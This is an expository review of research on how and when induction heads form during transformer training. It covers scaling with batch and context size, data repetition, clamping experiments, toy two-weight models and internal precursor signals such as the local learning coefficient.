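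$$N = UBC = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates needed for induction heads to form by about 23% but increases the number of tokens needed by about 55%.

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens have a correlation of 0.986. This overstates how well the equation predicts, because both numbers contain the factor $BC$, which varies enormously between the models and doesn't need to be predicted. A stricter test is to fit the equation to 80% of the models and predict the number of updates for the others. Over five such splits, the equation explained between 77% and 93% of the variation.

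Aoyama and colleagues also trained six configurations three times each, with different random seeds. The equation gives the right order of magnitude every time, but it can be off by more than a third:

| Batch size | Context size | Updates predicted | Updates observed (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
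| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

Model size had no detectable effect on when induction heads form. The best estimate is that a model ten times as large forms them after 0.6% fewer updates, though the data are compatible with anything from about 26% fewer to 33% more. This agrees with the earlier finding that the phase change comes at a similar point in models of very different sizes. It also suggests that researchers can use small models, which take less compute to train, to estimate the timing in large ones, at least up to about 7 billion parameters.

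Other settings probably matter too. For the small models of Olsson and colleagues, which used contexts of 8,192 tokens and batches of roughly 128 sequences, the equation predicts that induction heads would start forming after about 370 million tokens, but the phase change came at 1 to 3 billion. The learning rate may be one reason, since it was still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens. Aoyama and colleagues used the same peak learning rate and the same kind of schedule for every model they trained, so the constant in their equation may partly reflect that choice.

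Another possible reason is context length. Longer contexts put more tokens into each update and contain more repetition, both of which should help. But they also give the head more positions to choose from. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that this difficulty eventually outweighs the benefits, because the heads formed later in some of their runs with very long contexts. The largest miss in the table, for a context of 2,048 tokens, is consistent with their suspicion.

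Forming induction heads sooner doesn't always make a better model. With the training data fixed at a billion tokens and the context length at 1,024 tokens, a batch size of 64 gave the lowest final loss. With larger batches, the heads formed in fewer updates but the final loss was higher, probably because the model received fewer updates in total.

### What the training data must contain

Batch size and context size affect when induction heads form, but the data determine whether they form at all. A model has no reason to learn induction unless its training text repeats itself in a way that helps prediction. Aoyama and colleagues describe this with two quantities:

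- *Frequency*: the share of tokens that have already appeared in the same context.
- *Reliability*: the share of those repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before.

Frequency measures how often an induction head can make a prediction, and reliability measures how often that prediction would be right. In the sequence A B C A B D, the second A and the second B are repeats, so the frequency is 2/6. The head would correctly predict B after the second A, but it would wrongly predict C after the second B, so the reliability is 1/2.

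The researchers generated training text from the bigram statistics of web pages while forcing the second half of each 64-token sequence to have a chosen frequency and reliability. They trained 60 two-layer models on different combinations of the two. Induction heads formed only when both quantities were high enough, and reliability mattered more. Heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9, but not with the values swapped. Both settings produce the same number of repeated pairs, but copying would be wrong more often at the lower reliability.

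A formula fitted to these results gives the reliability at which the best head should reach a prefix-matching score of 0.5:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{0.156}{\text{frequency}^{\,0.378}}$$

If only 1% of tokens are repeats, the reliability has to be about 0.89. At 10% it has to be 0.37, and at 90% only 0.16.

These thresholds don't transfer directly to ordinary text. In 64-token stretches of the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, the frequency averages 0.17 and the reliability only 0.07. Models trained on this text with a 64-token context still form induction heads, although none formed in the generated data even at a reliability of 0.1. This is probably because repetition in real text is uneven. The word "the" can precede almost anything, but the first part of an unusual name nearly always precedes the second. The generated text applied the same rates to every token, and the researchers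 say it is an open question whether that is a sensible way to imitate language.

Repetition also explains why models don't form induction heads when trained on very short contexts. Models trained on ordinary text with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer formed none, and over 95% of such stretches contain no repeated pair. But in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Tom Lieberum reported that a model can easily learn induction with a context of just four tokens if the data are synthetic. He argued that the minimum length depends on how useful induction is for the data.

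In another experiment, Aoyama and colleagues kept the amount of repetition fixed and varied other properties of artificial languages. When repetition was frequent and reliable, these properties hardly mattered as long as each token's successors depended on the token. Near the threshold, induction heads formed with only one of the languages. Like natural language, it had a few very common tokens and many rare ones, and its tokens fell into groups with similar successors.

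When successors did not depend on the current token, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, the standard test for induction heads, even with a frequency and reliability of 0.9. But the other three measures improved, so these models had learned to continue repeated patterns in a way the test did not detect. Aoyama and colleagues could not explain this and suggest that the heads involved may use a different mechanism.

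## Why parts that need each other are learned suddenly

Batch size, context length and repetition in the data help to predict when induction heads form, but don't explain why the heads form so abruptly. A likely reason is that each head's effect depends on the strength of the other. In the worked example, a match added $5ab$ to the attention score, where $a$ was the strength of the previous-token head and $b$ the strength of the induction head's matching. While both are weak, strengthening only one hardly improves the model's predictions, so training strengthens each slowly.

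### A model with two weights

Suppose that a model has just two weights, $a$ and $b$, and that its loss depends only on their product:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-ab)^2$$

The loss is zero when $ab = 1$. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would lower the loss. In the limit of very small steps, known as gradient flow, the weights follow

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(1-ab) \qquad\qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(1-ab)$$

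Each weight therefore learns at a rate proportional to the other's value. When $b$ is 0.01, $a$ initially learns about a hundred times more slowly than when $b$ is 1.

In the table, both weights start at 0.01. The last column shows a second run that holds $b$ at 1, so only $a$ has to change.

| Time | $a$ and $b$ | $ab$ | Loss | Loss with $b$ held at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.500 | 0.490 |
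| 1 | 0.03 | 0.0007 | 0.499 | 0.066 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.009 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.462 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.297 | below 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.049 | below 0.001 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |

When both weights are trained, $ab$ reaches 0.1 after about 3.5 time units and 0.9 after about 5.7. With $b$ held at 1, $a$ reaches 0.9 after about 2.3 time units, and there is no plateau. At time 2.3 with both weights training, each has grown tenfold, but the loss has fallen by only about 2%.

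The jump is no faster than ordinary learning. In the joint run, $ab$ takes 2.2 time units to go from 0.1 to 0.9, and $a$ takes exactly as long when it learns alone. The joint run differs in the wait before the jump. Starting both weights ten times smaller makes that wait 2.3 units longer but doesn't change the jump.

Adding a third weight makes the delay much longer. With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$ and all three weights starting at 0.01, the product $abc$ reaches 0.1 after about 98 time units and 0.9 after about 100. The delay is longer because each weight learns at a rate proportional to the product of the other two, which both start small. Holding one of the three weights at 1 restores the two-weight model and cuts the time to reach 0.1 from 98 units to 3.5.

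Jermyn and Shlegeris (2022) proposed that loss curves with a long plateau and a sudden drop often arise because several parts of a model have to be right at once. An attention head is much more complicated than a single weight, so experiments are needed to test whether this explains induction heads.

### Holding parts fixed during training

If the explanation is right, giving a model one finished part from the start should shorten the plateau, and giving it all but one should remove it. Singh and colleagues tested this on the two-layer attention-only transformer described earlier, which had to label an image using two labelled examples. There were five possible labels, so guessing at random would give 20% accuracy. In normal training, accuracy first rose to about 50%, because the model had learned to put roughly equal probability on the two labels in the context. Accuracy stayed there for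 a while, then jumped to nearly 100%.

The researchers used a method they call clamping, which holds a chosen computation at its correct value throughout training so that the model only has to learn the rest. To keep things simple, they left just one head active in the second layer. They divided the circuit's work into five computations:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. It copies that token into the current position.
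3. The second-layer head reads its queries, keys and values from the right parts of the residual stream.
4. It matches each query with the same item among the keys.
5. It copies the label it attends to into the output.

Reading queries and keys correctly is part of matching, while reading values correctly is part of copying.

The researchers fixed activations rather than the weights of a finished part. Fixing the weights would have made the test unfair, because a new second layer learns slowly from a first layer that writes in unfamiliar directions. To clamp the previous-token attention, they set it to exactly 1 on the previous token. To clamp matching, they set the second-layer head's attention to exactly 1 on the correct label. To clamp copying, they used the head's attention scores for the two labels in the context directly as those labels' logits and ruled out all other labels.

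The researchers clamped the whole first layer in two passes. If the sequence was A 0 B 1 A, where letters are images and digits are labels, the second layer received A A 0 B A in the first pass. Each position contained the token before it, except for the first, which has no token before it, and the last. Those two kept their own tokens. The researchers recorded where the head attended. In the second pass, they gave the second layer the original sequence and made the head attend to the same positions.

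| Held fixed | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | all five computations | plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| previous-token attention | everything else | plateau and drop much as before |
| the whole first layer | the second-layer head | a sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 |
| first layer and matching | copying | smooth, with no plateau |
| copying | first layer and matching | a small plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 |
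| first layer and copying | matching queries with keys | close to smooth |

(The iterations appear to be training sequences, not weight updates, since a standard run used about a million sequences in batches of 32.)

The jump still occurred when previous-token attention was perfect. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that the jump depends only on the first head learning where to attend. Even with the entire first layer in place, the second-layer head still learned suddenly, because it had to learn matching and copying together.

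Singh and colleagues conclude from these runs that three subcircuits interact: the first layer's previous-token operation, the matching of queries with keys, and the copying of labels. Earlier researchers had concentrated on the first two because they assumed copying was easy. The three-weight model represents this result fairly well, and Singh and colleagues used a similar model with three vectors to motivate their experiment.

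The evidence is better for copying and matching than for the first layer. When everything else is in place, the model learns copying smoothly and matching almost smoothly. No clamp left only the first layer to learn, so we can only infer that the model would also learn it smoothly by itself. The first-layer clamp also makes the task somewhat easier than the real one, because the second layer never has to separate a position's own token from the stored previous token. Singh and colleagues accepted this because a jump that still occurs on an easier task is stronger evidence.

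They also tried clamping several first-layer heads to previous-token attention. This made little difference until they clamped all eight, which slowed learning severely. They suspect that some first-layer heads normally help with copying, which fits the value composition they found in the finished model.

Training the model normally and measuring each part at a series of checkpoints can mislead, as the two-weight model shows. Suppose we set $b$ to 1 at each moment of the joint run and calculate the loss, to see how good $a$ is by itself. The loss is 0.43 at time 2, 0.14 at time 4 and 0.01 at time 5, so $a$ also seems to improve suddenly, but only because $b$ was small while $a$ was being learned. Singh and colleagues found the same with copying. When they gave each checkpoint from a normal run perfect matching, copying seemed to appear in a jump, although it developed smoothly in the clamped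 run.

### What delays each part

If the three parts depend on each other, a delay in any one delays the whole circuit. Singh and colleagues used clamping to find which part caused the delay when they made the task harder.

Increasing either the number of image classes or the number of possible labels delayed the jump, and the full model's loss curve looked much the same in both cases. With the other parts clamped, however, more classes slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while more labels made copying much slower to learn and didn't affect matching. This makes sense because matching has to tell the images apart and copying has to tell the labels apart. Clamping only the first layer did not separate the two causes, since both changes still slowed learning in the second-layer head.

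In a language model, the same tokens serve as items and labels, so a larger vocabulary should make both operations harder. Singh and colleagues mention only the effect on copying. They suggest that large vocabularies, which developers often prefer because they fit more text into a context, may delay the formation of induction heads, but they did not test this on language.

### The order in which the parts form

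The two-weight model treats its weights as interchangeable, but the parts of a transformer differ in how much they can learn before the others are ready. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) studied this with sequences of characters. Most characters followed the letter statistics of Shakespeare's text, but each of a few "trigger" characters was always followed by the same character within a sequence, and that character changed from one sequence to the next. A model could therefore learn what follows a trigger only from the context.

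An ordinary two-layer transformer predicted these characters with 95% accuracy or better after their first appearance, while a one-layer transformer managed about 55%. To see how the circuit forms, Bietti and colleagues simplified the two-layer model until only three matrices had to learn. One controlled the second head's output (copying), another its attention (matching), and the third the first head's attention to the previous token. They froze different combinations for the first 300 iterations:

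- With the output matrix frozen, the two attention matrices learned nothing.
- The output matrix learned the right associations even when both attention matrices were frozen, although the model's predictions remained poor.
- Matching was easier to learn with previous-token attention frozen than the other way round, but the two seemed to benefit from learning together.

Copying can be learned first because a head with untrained attention attends about equally to every position, so its output is an average of the whole context. When a trigger appears for a second time, the character that should follow is always in that average, while other characters are no more common than usual. This gives the output matrix a weak but consistent signal. In a simplified setting, Bietti and colleagues prove that three gradient steps can build the circuit if the first changes copying, the second matching, and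 the third previous-token attention.

Muşat and colleagues find the same order by a different method. Their simplified transformer has 19 quantities that training can change. Three of these are enough for an induction head, and they correspond closely to the subcircuits that Singh and colleagues found by clamping. Muşat and colleagues worked out how long each of the three takes to first reach ½, which they count as emerging, when the context contains $N$ pairs of items and labels.

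| Part | Order | Time needed grows with |
|---|---|---|
| output of the attended label | first | $N$ |
| matching | second | $N^2$ |
| previous-token attention | last | $N^2$ |

Doubling the number of pairs should therefore make copying take about twice as long to learn, and the whole circuit about four times as long. When the researchers trained the model with different values of $N$, the learning times approached this pattern.

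At first, the second head outputs an average in which the correct label has a share of roughly $1/N$, so the signal for learning to copy is also about that size. Once copying works, the second head can improve by attending to the right label, but it needs a trace of the previous token to match against. The untrained first head provides a faint one because it averages the tokens so far. In the sequence A 0 B 1, its average at the position of 0 covers two tokens and gives A a weight of ½, while its average at the position of 1 covers four tokens and gives A a weight of ¼. A later A therefore matches the stored average at 0 slightly better. In a long context these traces are also of order $1/N$, so the signal for learning to match is of order $1/N^2$. Once copying and matching both work, the first head gets a strong signal and quickly learns to attend to the previous token.

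In the two-weight model, if $a$ and $b$ both start at zero, neither ever changes, because each learns at a rate proportional to the other. Muşat and colleagues also start all their weights at zero, but their circuit still forms because equal attention to everything already does a little of each head's job. A part that can learn early also helps the others learn sooner. In the two-weight model, if $b$ starts at 0.5 and $a$ at 0.01, the product reaches 0.1 after about 0.4 time units, compared with 3.5 when both start at 0.01.

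Context length may also explain why perfect previous-token attention made so little difference in the clamping experiment. The context there had only two pairs, so an untrained first head that spread its attention equally over the tokens so far would give the right item a weight of ½ or ¼ at each label. Making its attention perfect would make the signal only two to four times stronger. At the 500th token of a text, the same change would make it 500 times stronger, so the clamp might make a much bigger difference in a language model.

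The proof about timing assumes that only the three quantities can change, that all items and labels are perpendicular to each other, and that the question is always about the last pair. In the item-label task, the model makes one prediction per sequence, so a longer context only adds more wrong answers and brings none of the benefits it has in ordinary text. This is why the proof's prediction seems to contradict the equation that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to language models, in which longer contexts reduce the number of updates before induction heads form.

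### Whether a simpler solution holds learning back

The plateau at 50% accuracy suggests another explanation for the delay. Singh and colleagues' model had already learned a partial solution, giving equal weight to both labels in the context. Perhaps models are slow to learn the right solution because they first learn an easier one.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, found evidence for this. They trained two-layer attention-only transformers on sequences that mostly used only two or three symbols. A different random Markov chain produced each sequence, so the model had to estimate from the context how often each symbol follows each other symbol. It went through three stages:

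1. It gave every symbol the same probability.
2. It predicted each symbol according to how often it had appeared in the context.
3. It predicted each symbol according to how often it had followed the current symbol.

In the context 1 2 1 2 1 2 1, counting symbols, as in the second stage, gives 2 a probability of 3/7, or 0.43. The third stage requires an induction head, which uses only the symbols that followed the earlier 1s. All three were 2s. The best estimate adds one imaginary observation of each symbol, so that a short context doesn't produce certainty, and gives 2 a probability of $(3+1)/(3+2) = 0.8$.

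The loss fell quickly to the level of the second stage, stayed near it for a long time and then fell quickly again. To test whether the second stage was causing the delay, Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains in which the frequency of the symbols carries no information. These models learned much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original kind of chain.

A simplified version of the model suggests how the delay might arise. The first gradient step pushes the second layer towards matching each symbol with itself, but it pushes the first layer mainly towards the current token. The previous position becomes dominant only at the second step. If the second layer has hardly moved by then, it still attends almost uniformly, and together with a first layer that looks at the current token, it counts symbols, as the second stage requires. When symbol frequencies carry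 no information, the strong early push towards the current token disappears.

The original paper says only that the simpler solution "may delay" the final one, while the workshop version of *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* drops the "may". The more cautious wording seems right, because removing the frequency signal also changes the chains in other ways. With two symbols, for example, equal frequencies mean that each symbol is equally likely to switch to the other, so the model has to estimate one number instead of two. Some of the speedup could come from such differences.

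Much of this account agrees with the others. Edelman and colleagues also find that the first layer's learning signal depends on how close the second layer is to its correct weights, much as in the two-weight model. As in the work of Bietti and colleagues, their simplified model learns the second layer first, though they say the evidence for this order is less clear in the transformer itself.

Researchers disagree about whether the simpler solution is an obstacle or a step on the way. That solution is to count the symbols in the context, which a head does when it can copy but attends equally to everything. Edelman et al. see this as a distraction, while Bietti et al. and Muşat et al. see it as the first stage of building the circuit, since matching gets no useful signal until copying works.

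The number of symbols probably matters. With two or three symbols, copying is very easy to learn, so a stage that teaches it helps little. Bietti and colleagues used 65 characters, and Singh and colleagues found that copying becomes much harder to learn as the number of labels grows. In a language model with 50,000 tokens, the same stage could help far more. The simplified model of Edelman and colleagues can't show this benefit because copying is built into it.

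The clamping experiments help to separate the two explanations. With the first layer and copying held fixed, the model could still learn the simpler solution of giving both labels equal weight, and it started close to that solution. Even so, the loss curve was close to smooth. The long plateau appeared when several parts had to learn together. A simpler solution can probably make such a plateau longer, but it doesn't seem able to cause one by itself.

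### Whether particular training examples trigger the jump

In all these explanations, the cause is inside the model. The jump might instead come from the data, if especially useful examples happened to arrive at the right moment. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) tested this in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, using Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters.

Chen and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how a result would change if one training example had counted slightly more. Researchers usually apply these to a model's loss, but Chen's team applied them to individual attention heads to estimate how much each example had contributed to a head's behaviour. The team analysed every example in a window of training around when the heads form.

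The top 10% of examples accounted for up to half of the total influence. Many of the most influential were highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX files, and some were nonsense, like "Aczg" repeated over and over. To check the estimates, the researchers retrained the models. Removing the most influential examples (at most 10% of all examples) delayed or held back the induction heads, and duplicating such examples made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating randomly chosen examples had little effect. In every case, the heads eventually reached similar scores.

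But these influential examples were spread evenly across 100-step stretches of training, even though the induction scores jumped. The researchers also replaced the influential examples from steps 1,400 to 1,500, when the heads were forming, with influential examples from earlier or later in training. The replacements worked well wherever they came from. Even when the researchers randomly ignored 95% of the examples in that window, the induction scores rose noticeably.

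This is good evidence that no special batch of data triggers the jump. It is weaker evidence of what does, since useful examples would arrive at a steady rate in any well-shuffled training set. The two-weight model jumps even though its data supply is constant, because its target never changes. The same example has a small effect while both weights are small and a large effect later, when each weight has grown enough to speed up the other's growth.

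Chen and colleagues instead interpret their results as a steady accumulation, in which the jump happens by itself once the model has seen enough tokens, and influential examples shorten the wait because they carry more of the needed signal. The two-weight model also predicts that better examples make the jump happen earlier, but in that model the parts don't accumulate steadily before the jump, because each one's growth speeds up the other's.

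The method can't settle this because it measures only an example's direct effect on the head in question. It excludes the indirect help an example gives by strengthening the previous-token head, which makes the induction head easier to learn. Chen and colleagues left this out deliberately because they had no clean way to separate it from the direct effect, but the two-weight model depends on this interaction.

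The timing of the phase change also fits poorly with a fixed threshold in tokens. If a model needed to see a set number of tokens, a batch one twentieth the size would require 20 times as many updates, but Aoyama and colleagues' equation predicts only about three times as many. A small batch gives a noisier estimate of the direction in which the weights should move, but the estimate is the same on average. This probably also explains why the heads kept developing when the model learned from only 5% of the examples.

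## Signals that come before the behaviour

The circuit's effect depends on the product of the two heads' strengths, so both heads can change a great deal while the model's predictions hardly improve. Internal measurements might therefore reveal the circuit before its effects show in the model's outputs. This depends on the test for the behaviour, since an internal signal can appear before one behavioural sign of induction but after another.

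### Three tests for the behaviour

The behaviour could count as measurable when it shows up in any of these:

- *Average loss*: the loss on ordinary text, where the phase change appears as a small bump.
- *Loss on repeated text*: the loss on the second copy of a random sequence, compared with the first.
- *Accuracy on repeated text*: how often the model ranks the right token first in the second copy.

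Suppose a half-formed circuit raises the right token's logit by 1. On repeated random tokens, this lowers the loss by almost 1 nat, which is easy to detect. Accuracy hardly changes, because the right token's logit still has to be the highest of about 50,000. If the logits otherwise vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, this happens in only about one in a thousand predictions.

The average loss hardly changes either. In 64-token stretches of web text, an induction head could correctly predict only about 1.2% of tokens from an earlier pair, based on figures from Aoyama and colleagues, so an improvement of 1 nat on those tokens lowers the average loss by 0.012 nats.

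The loss on repeated random tokens is therefore the strictest baseline for a precursor signal. If a signal appears before accuracy rises but not before this loss falls, a researcher could get the same warning from the model's outputs.

In the models that Aoyama and colleagues trained, the prefix-matching score rose shortly before accuracy did. The score is therefore an early sign of the rise in accuracy, but only for someone who already knows what to look for.

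A signal's lead over the behaviour also has to be longer than the gap between checkpoints, or nobody will see it. Aoyama and colleagues used the Pythia models because they knew of no other public family with early enough checkpoints. The first OLMo checkpoint they considered was taken after 4 billion tokens of training, which is probably after the phase change.

### Previous-token attention

The simplest candidate for an early signal is how much attention a head pays to the previous token. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, measured this during the training of a two-layer attention-only model with about 3 million parameters. In the two first-layer heads that ended up in the circuit, previous-token attention rose from about step 6,500. Prefix matching in the two induction heads began to rise about 2,000 steps later,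 at about step 8,500, and in-context learning improved in the same period. That lead was nearly a quarter of the training up to step 8,500.

In larger models, the lead is harder to see. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) examined 22 checkpoints each of Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M. In both models, the main previous-token head's score rose from 0.37 at step 512 (about 1.1 billion tokens) to 0.95 at step 1,000 (about 2.1 billion). Induction and the improvement on the second copy of a random sequence both followed in the same window, between 1 and 4 billion tokens. Any lead over the most sensitive test was therefore a few billion tokens at most.

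Bietti and colleagues and Muşat and colleagues found the opposite order in simplified models, where previous-token attention came last. The likely reason is that previous-token attention helps predict ordinary text even without an induction head. Hoogland and colleagues saw some first-layer heads attend more to the previous token between steps 900 and 6,500, while the model was learning common sequences of three and four tokens. In the synthetic tasks, information about the previous token is useless until an induction head can match against it.

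Previous-token attention is a poor early signal for the same reason. A one-layer model can have a head that attends to the previous token but can't form the two-head circuit. A rise in this attention shows only that one part of the circuit is available, and a researcher has to know about the other part to see why that matters.

Li also tested whether a head's weights identify it as a future previous-token head before it behaves like one. The Pythia models use rotary position encoding, in which one component of a head's query and key weights lets it tell one direction in the text from the other. Li ranked the heads by this component's share of those weights. At step 512, the future previous-token head was in the third or fourth percentile, although it already attended to the previous token much more than chance. By step 1,000, it was in the top tenth.

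Picking the highest-ranking heads at step 512 would have missed the right one. Li registered this question before downloading any checkpoints and reports a negative answer. A finished previous-token head has distinctive weights under this encoding, but they become distinctive only as the head starts to work.

### Composition between the future heads

A researcher can compute composition scores at every checkpoint without running the model. In the two-layer model, Hoogland and colleagues found that the future previous-token heads and induction heads began to compose between steps 900 and 6,500, at least 2,000 steps before prefix matching started to rise. This composition is one of the earliest signals reported for this circuit.

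They conclude that the foundations of the circuit appear before any measurable change in outputs or attention patterns. This is too broad, because the model was learning common token sequences in the same period and some heads were already attending more to the previous token. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that the heads began to compose before *induction* was measurable.

The researchers also knew from the finished model which heads to follow. Someone watching the run as it happened would have had to follow every pair, and other pairs compose too. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of model in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* and found that key composition also rose between heads that mainly predict multigrams, their term for common sequences of tokens. Those heads were starting to work together,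 but the rise had nothing to do with induction.

In the Pythia models, Li did not see the composition score clearly rise before the behaviour. The score between the heads that later became the previous-token head and the induction heads was still at its baseline at 0.5 billion tokens, and it rose in the same window as the behaviour. The difference may come from the models or from the wide spacing of Li's checkpoints.

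The matching term in the induction head's QK circuit would be a more specific signal, because its diagonal shows whether the head matches each token with itself. In the simplified transformer of Muşat and colleagues, matching emerged before previous-token attention, so a rising diagonal could give a warning before the circuit was complete. However, a researcher would have to choose a pair of heads and expect them to match identical tokens, which is close to already knowing what induction is.

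### Progress measures

A *progress measure* is a quantity that improves smoothly before an abrupt change in behaviour and has a causal link to it. In the best-known example, from *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

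The model soon answered every training pair correctly but failed on the test pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

By analysing the finished model, Nanda and colleagues worked out that it represents numbers as angles and adds the angles. For the inputs $a$ and $b$, it gives each possible answer $c$ a logit of approximately

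$$\sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right)$$

where $k$ takes only the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which they call the key frequencies, and $\alpha_k$ is the strength of each wave. At the right answer, every cosine equals 1. At other answers, the waves partly cancel.

Nanda and colleagues then went back to earlier checkpoints and calculated two losses:

- *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies remain. It shows how well the new mechanism would do without the memorised answers.
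- *Excluded loss* is the loss when the key frequencies are gone and everything else remains. It shows how much the model depends on the new mechanism.

Both measures changed steadily before test accuracy jumped. The model first memorised the training pairs, then built the general mechanism while keeping the memorised answers. It finally lost those answers because the training method steadily pushed its weights to be small. Test accuracy jumped only in this last phase, after the general mechanism had formed.

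This is a clear case of an internal signal that comes before the behaviour, but measuring it requires the finished model. Both losses are calculated from the key frequencies, which the researchers found by analysing a network that had already learned to add. The measures can explain a past training run, but using them on a new one requires expecting the model to learn the same algorithm.

A similar measure would probably give less warning for induction. In the addition model, the memorised answers kept the test from revealing a mechanism that already worked. Repeated random tokens already remove almost everything else that could help the model predict, so the loss on them measures much the same thing as restricted loss, without requiring access to the model's internals.

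Reddy's 2023 paper, *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning in an in-context classification task*, comes closer to a progress measure for induction. Muşat and colleagues describe its model of an induction head as having three parameters, which set the attention scores directly. Tracking such parameters through training could show which part of the mechanism is delaying the others. But choosing them requires an account of how induction works, so researchers can't use them to anticipate an ability that no one has described.

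### The local learning coefficient

The *local learning coefficient* (LLC) does not require an account of the mechanism. It measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights around a given point. Take all the nearby weights whose loss is within a small tolerance $\epsilon$ of the loss at that point. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, their volume shrinks approximately as

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

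where $\lambda$ is the LLC. (The full formula also has a logarithmic factor.) Halving the tolerance therefore divides the volume by $2^{\lambda}$.

For example, suppose a model has one weight $w$ and its loss is $w^2$. The loss is below $\epsilon$ when $w$ is between $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so halving $\epsilon$ leaves 71% of the range, and the LLC is ½. If the loss is $w^4$, the bottom of the curve is flatter, halving $\epsilon$ leaves 84% of the range, and the LLC is ¼. A lower LLC means more changes to the weights barely raise the loss, so researchers also interpret the LLC as a measure of the model's complexity.

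A real model has far too many weights for anyone to calculate this volume. Researchers instead perturb the weights with noise that favours low loss and stays near the starting point $w^*$, then measure how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\ell_n(w)\right] - \ell_n(w^*)\right)$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ samples, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the noise favours low loss. Strictly, the theory applies only at a local minimum of the loss, and a model in the middle of training is unlikely to be at one. Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of their estimates more than the values.

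Hoogland and colleagues divided the training of their two-layer model into stages wherever the LLC curve levelled off. They then checked what the model had learned in each stage:

| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token tends to follow which. |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three and four tokens, and the future circuit's heads began to compose. |
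| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads formed, and the LLC fell. |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and in-context learning improved. |
| after 17,000 | The researchers found no significant change. |

The stage boundaries separate the two halves of the circuit, even though the researchers located them without measuring either head. This is impressive for a measure that contains no information about attention or repeated text. The LLC also began to fall about 2,000 steps before the induction heads started to form.

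But the fall coincided with the previous-token heads forming, so it gave no earlier warning than watching previous-token attention would have. A researcher also can't confirm a plateau without seeing some of the curve after it. The LLC indicates only that something is changing, and Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that someone then has to work out what.

A falling LLC can accompany a new component, a simplification or a loss of robustness, so it doesn't reliably mean that an ability is on the way. Hoogland and colleagues trained a second transformer to do linear regression from examples in its context. Its LLC fell between steps 40,000 and 320,000, long after it had learned to use the context. In that period, many of its normalisation weights went to zero and it became worse at handling unusually large inputs. The Alignment Forum post *measuring structure development in algorithmic transformers*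 reports that the LLC also fell as a model found more structured solutions with specialised heads.

The evidence that the LLC is closely tied to development is also preliminary. An earlier version of *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, by Hoogland et al., claimed in its title that degeneracy (the flatness that the LLC measures) "drives" development. The published version drops that word from the title, and its abstract reports only "suggestive evidence" of a link.

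### Following individual heads

Wang and colleagues adapted the LLC to single heads by perturbing only one head's weights at a time. In a two-layer model with 16 heads, the heads' LLC curves started out similar and then separated during training. Groups based on the curves' shapes matched what the heads did at the end of training. Induction heads had low values, as expected from their simple rule, while heads that had memorised many token sequences had high ones.

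The two induction heads, 1.6 and 1.7, finished with almost the same value on ordinary training data. On code, 1.6 had a much higher value than 1.7, and it turned out to matter more for repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters. The curves also showed that the two heads developed in-context learning at different times, which a measurement of the whole model would not separate.

Wang and colleagues also found a circuit they had not known about. They recalculated each head's coefficient on text from a one-layer model, so that it reflected only simple patterns. Partway through training, several first-layer heads lost information about these patterns, even though they still seemed to help predict them. The researchers suspected that these heads had begun to support heads in the second layer. Further tests supported this. A second-layer head that helps close brackets came to depend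 on these first-layer heads when the brackets were nested.

So a measure that assumes no particular mechanism can lead researchers to a composition they were not looking for. But here they found it after training, and with a lot of help from other methods. Wang and colleagues say they could not have grouped the heads confidently without seeing how the curves developed over the whole run.

*Embryology of a Language Model*, a later paper from the same line of research, uses *susceptibilities*, which indicate how strongly a component responds when the data shift slightly towards a chosen pattern. For induction patterns, these were small and negative until about step 2,000. They then rose slowly, and sometime before step 10,000 they began to rise quickly. If this model followed the timetable that Hoogland and colleagues reported, the slow rise started some 6,500 steps before prefix matching did.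 But the researchers first had to sort the data into induction patterns and other patterns, so they already knew what to look for.

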